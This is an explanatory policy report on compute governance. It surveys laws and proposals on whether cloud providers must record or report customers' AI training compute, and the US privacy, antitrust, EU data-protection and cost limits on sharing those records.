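Employees may know things the reported figures don't show, such as whether a cluster the company declared as inference capacity was training a new model. A large run needs engineers, data-centre staff and managers, so a false report would be hard to hide from all of them. But a regulator can't schedule a tip-off as it can an audit, and staff may stay silent if they fear losing their jobs. Mitch and colleagues include whistleblower reporting and legal protections in their government-enforced model, but not in their models for federal purchasing or industry-led certification.

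## Legal duties and privacy limits on sharing usage records

As of December 2026, most legal duties tied to training compute fall on the companies that develop AI models. A developer must notify the European Commission if a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, and has duties in California if it passes 10²⁶. Neither law requires a cloud company to tell anyone how many chip-hours a customer used. The closest duty is in a US export rule of November 2026, which requires some data centres to find out whether they supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned customers. Earlier US attempts to involve cloud companies went further, but none is in force.

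### The US order of 2023 and the cloud proposal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, introduced the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers had to tell the federal government about models above it and share their safety test results. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Their owners had to report each cluster's location and total computing power, but not who was using it.

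Another clause told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce published its proposal in January 2024, and Tim Fist, who co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*, analysed it for Welch (2024) in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* Cloud companies would have had to identify their customers, make foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers' training runs within 15 days. Each report would have covered the amount of compute, the expected start and end dates, and the security of the model's weights. It would also have included the customer's name, address, source of payment and IP addresses, according to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology.

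The proposal's definition covered models with at least tens of billions of weights, left Commerce to decide which capabilities were dangerous, and set no compute threshold. A cloud company knows a customer's chip-hours but not the size or abilities of the customer's model, so it could not have applied this definition from its own records. Fist wanted Commerce to use the order's compute thresholds instead.

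President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, removing the basis for the training-run reports. The identity checks came from an order Trump signed in January 2021, so Commerce could still have introduced them. CNAS noted that no such duty was in force as of June 2026.

### California's customer check

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, came closer to making compute records a legal tool. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Most of the bill concerned developers, but one clause applied to anyone who operated a cluster of about the size specified in Biden's order. When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model.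 The operator would also have had to keep its records for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request.

Like Egan and Heim's scheme, the clause required checks based on the amount of compute a customer used. It covered both American and foreign customers. But it did not specify the period over which to add up a customer's use or what utilisation to assume, so two operators could have disagreed about whether the same customer required checks.

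Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The customer check therefore did not become law, and California's next AI safety law did not include it.

### Duties on developers

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations comes from the EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024. The Act presumes that any model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", which places the model in a category with stricter duties. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the developer learns that it will, but can argue that the model does not belong in the category. The Commission can change the threshold without a new Act.

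The AI Act does not require cloud companies to record or report how much compute their customers use. It uses the term "provider" for the developer of a model, which can be confused with a compute provider. The Commission's guidelines on measuring compute also address developers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027. Neither law requires compute providers to record or report customers' use.

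All three laws therefore rely on developers to calculate their own compute. Cloud companies' chip-hour records could expose a large undercount, but regulators don't routinely receive those records under any of these laws.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three proposals in Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The main provisions Transformer describes concern developers rather than cloud companies' records. Evaluators inside a developer could presumably examine how it used its own chips, which cloud companies cannot report.

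### The export rule of November 2026

The US Commerce Department told companies in 2009 and again in 2014 that export controls did not cover supplying computing power over the internet (law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips they could not buy. In November 2026, Commerce narrowed this exemption with a rule on overseas data centres (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

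The rule applies to data centres that supply a "significant volume" of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know such a data centre will use them. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, and one that already had them must get a licence within 90 days to continue.

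Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, the score export rules have used since 2022. It is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s or 86 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

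This limit is much lower than the thresholds for training runs. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations and about a year to perform 10²⁵. The limit is also easier for a data centre to apply because it depends on the capacity supplied, which the operator can calculate from the type and number of chips without estimating utilisation.

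Other parts of the rule depend on facts that billing records don't contain. Data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. A company such as ByteDance, the Chinese firm that created TikTok, could use the same chips for recommendations or for training a language model. An operator relying on the exemption would need the customer's assurance or some of the technical checks researchers have proposed for telling workloads apart.

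The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. US-headquartered companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Morrison Foerster says these reports come from whoever exports or transfers the chips, so this duty differs from reporting cloud customers' use.

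The largest gap is the United States itself. Sales to companies operating inside the country are not exports, so the rule does not cover rentals from US data centres. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an estimate from the Center for Technology and Statecraft that US data centres provide about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips. ByteDance accounts for most of this. The centre expected the company to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 60,000 such chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks.

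#### Bills that would cover US data centres

The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by defining remote access to computing power as an export. The House had passed it by May 2026 (Tan, 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*), but it has not become law. The bill would mainly give Commerce the power to write rules, and if Commerce used that power, cloud companies would have to check that their buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed. The central change would be to who may rent the chips, though Commerce could also require companies to keep usage records.

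In June 2026 two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Who has the main duties | Must compute providers record or report customers' use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
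| EU AI Act | In force | Developers above 10²⁵ operations | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large developers | No |
| US export rule on remote access | In force | Chip exporters and overseas data centres | They must check ownership and know whether supply exceeds the limit |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House, not law | Cloud companies, if Commerce writes rules | Not directly |
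| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June 2026 | Nobody, as reports are voluntary | No, but they could report suspected misuse |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposals | Developers | Not among the main provisions Transformer describes |

### Why US law protects totals less than content

A US law requiring cloud companies to hand over usage records would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Courts ask whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy in what the government examined. Lu argues that the answer is probably different for a customer's usage totals than for the data the customer processes.

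Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect the numbers a caller dialled, because the phone company recorded them for its own business. The Court distinguished the numbers from the conversation itself. Appeals courts have since treated IP addresses similarly. By analogy, Lu expects that the Fourth Amendment would not protect records such as how much compute a customer bought, but would still protect encrypted training data.

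The analogy is strong for monthly chip-hours, which a cloud company must count to bill customers, but weaker for detailed measurements. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected location records held by phone companies, partly because they revealed so much about a person's life. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), it held that using a thermal camera to detect activity inside a home was a search. A second-by-second record of a cluster's power draw also reveals activity that outsiders could not otherwise see. Courts give homes special protection and might not extend it to a data centre, but a regulator would face less legal risk asking for totals than for power traces.

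A statute may stop a company from volunteering a record even where the Constitution allows the government to obtain it. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, which seems to include cloud providers. It generally forbids them to give customer records to a government body voluntarily, with exceptions for customer consent, certain emergencies and the protection of the company's own rights or property. The government can demand some records with a subpoena and others with a court order.

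The Act does not place the same limit on sharing non-content records with private parties. A cloud company might therefore be free to give a customer's chip-hours to an independent auditor but not to Commerce. This is a problem for schemes in which providers voluntarily report suspicious customers to a regulator. Providers could ask customers to consent in their contracts, or Congress could authorise the reports. The sponsors of the Cloud Security Act say their bill would give companies the legal clarity to make such reports.

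These protections may matter less for the foreign customers that US policy focuses on. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner with no significant connection to the United States from a search abroad. Tan notes that foreign intelligence law already lets the US government collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners overseas. Records about an American developer would need more care.

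### When a provider acts for the government

The Fourth Amendment does not normally restrict a private company that examines its customers' data for its own reasons. But if the company searches mainly to help the government, a court may treat it as a government agent, and the search must then meet constitutional standards. Courts use several tests, which consider whether the government compelled the search, how closely it was involved, and what the company intended.

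Cases about child sexual abuse material are the best guide. Federal law requires online platforms to report such material when they find it but does not require them to look for it. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it chose to scan files for known images. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), another appeals court accepted Facebook's statement that it had an independent business reason for scanning.

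Lu concludes that the January 2024 proposal would not have turned cloud companies into government agents, because it required them to report training runs they knew about but not to search for them. A duty to inspect training data would be much riskier, since providers do not normally inspect it and design some services to make inspection impossible. Counting chip-hours is among the least risky options because providers already do it for their own purposes. If customers have no protected privacy in the totals, adding them up would probably not be a search.

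If providers have to report only what they know, they have an incentive to avoid the duty by not asking questions. A compute threshold would partly solve this, because a provider can't claim to be unaware of hours it has billed.

The government can usually examine what a private company has already found, but it may need a warrant to look further. Two appeals courts have ruled that officials exceeded the company's search when they opened files that software had flagged but no employee had viewed, while two others allowed similar searches. A regulator may therefore need a warrant to demand the data behind a customer's job that a classifier has labeled as training, even if an employee could lawfully have examined that data first.

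Courts have disagreed about whether customers give up their privacy by accepting contract terms that allow a company to inspect their files. In Lu's reading, the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not state that the companies will monitor customers' content for law enforcement, so the terms may be too vague to count as consent.

Cloud companies could also object on their own behalf under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts are more willing to uphold compelled commercial disclosures if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is reasonable. A statement that a customer used 50 million chip-hours would probably meet these conditions, but a judgement that the customer's model could help with cyberattacks might not. Lu argues that an order to write software for decrypting customers' data would probably be unconstitutional.

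### Sharing records between providers

To find a training run split among several cloud companies, someone has to combine their records. Antitrust law makes it risky for the companies to do this among themselves, because they could also use a shared list of customers and chip-hours to compete less. For example, a company that knew how much a customer rented elsewhere could judge whether the customer had a real alternative and, if not, charge that customer more.

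US law allows some exchanges of information between competitors. Courts usually weigh the effects of an exchange, and they are most suspicious when the information is current and detailed and the market has few sellers. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against box makers that told each other, on request, what they had recently charged particular customers. A system for looking up particular customers' chip-hours would have some of the same features, although chip-hours are not prices. EU competition law also restricts exchanges of sensitive commercial information.

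Many industries once used US government guidance to make such exchanges legally safer. The guidance called for an outside party to collect the data, for the data to be more than three months old, and for at least five companies to contribute to each published figure so that nobody could identify one company's share. The Justice Department withdrew the guidance in 2023. A system for detecting split training could not have met these conditions anyway, because it needs recent records about individual customers.

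A central body could receive the records and tell providers only that a customer's combined total had passed a limit, so each provider would learn little about its rivals' business. Congress could also give the system explicit legal protection, as it did for banks that follow certain rules when sharing information about suspected money laundering. Without such protection, cloud companies' lawyers would have good reason to advise against joining.

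### EU data protection and trade secrets

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, which is information about identifiable people. A company's monthly chip-hours are not usually personal data, but the names of its directors, the home addresses of its owners and the IP addresses of its staff can be. The GDPR is therefore more likely to apply to the identity checks that accompany a usage record than to the record itself.

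A cloud company needs a legal basis for processing personal data in usage records. A reporting duty under EU or member state law would provide one, but a duty under US law would not count in the same way. The company might instead rely on its legitimate interests, but it would have to weigh them against the rights of the people concerned. It would also need a lawful way to send personal data to a US regulator.

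EU law can also restrict the transfer of usage totals that contain no personal data. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU when this would conflict with EU or national law. A US government demand for a European developer's usage records could therefore place a US cloud company under conflicting obligations in US and EU law. An agreement between the governments would resolve this more reliably than a clause in the customer's contract.

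Usage records may also qualify as trade secrets if they have commercial value because rivals do not know them and the company takes reasonable steps to protect them. For example, rivals could infer from a sudden rise in chip-hours that a developer had begun training its next large model. Trade-secret law does not generally prevent disclosures that another law requires, but regulators would need to strictly limit access to the records and their publication.

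The privacy concern is greater when the cloud company competes with its customer. Under the January 2024 proposal, US cloud companies would have reported information about foreign customers' training practices. Fist asked whether a French AI laboratory would accept an American cloud company tracking which models the laboratory was developing. A report limited to chip type and total hours would reveal much less.

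### Cost and lost customers

Cloud companies object that they would have to pay for the checks and could lose business to competitors that don't have to run them. Tan expects these companies to do much of the customer vetting, because the Commerce Department already struggles to enforce its controls on physical chips. Data centres abroad might also switch to Chinese chips to avoid American rules. Tan thinks a shortage of Chinese chips for export limits this risk for now.

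Supporters reply that very few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model. In September 2024, Commerce estimated that no more than 15 companies would exceed the thresholds in a separate proposal for developers and cluster owners. A customer that has used close to 10²⁶ operations has usually spent tens of millions of dollars, so even a careful identity check would add little to the bill.

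Whether that reply holds depends on how the law is written. The January 2024 proposal required cloud companies to identify foreign customers of all sizes, so they would also have had to find out which of their smaller customers were foreign. The export rule of November 2026 has a limit, but renting 760 H100s for a year costs only about $13 million at $2 per chip-hour, and a data centre has to establish who owns any customer of that size before it knows whether the rule applies. Egan and Heim's scheme would affect far fewer customers because its threshold is set at the level of leading models.

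A few customers can still provide a lot of revenue. Tan cites a $1.2 billion deal in which the Chinese company Tencent rented 15,000 Blackwell chips from a Japanese cloud company. Reporting such a customer's chip-hours would not by itself end the contract, but refusing a licence could. The industry's argument about lost revenue is therefore stronger against limits on access than against a duty to keep records.

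Some customers may leave to avoid scrutiny. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres outside the United States because the US government can gather intelligence more easily inside the country. A reporting duty that applied only to American data centres could push more of these customers abroad, where the US government would see less of what they used. Extending the duty to foreign data centres would reduce the incentive to leave, but other governments may resist having American rules enforced on their territory.
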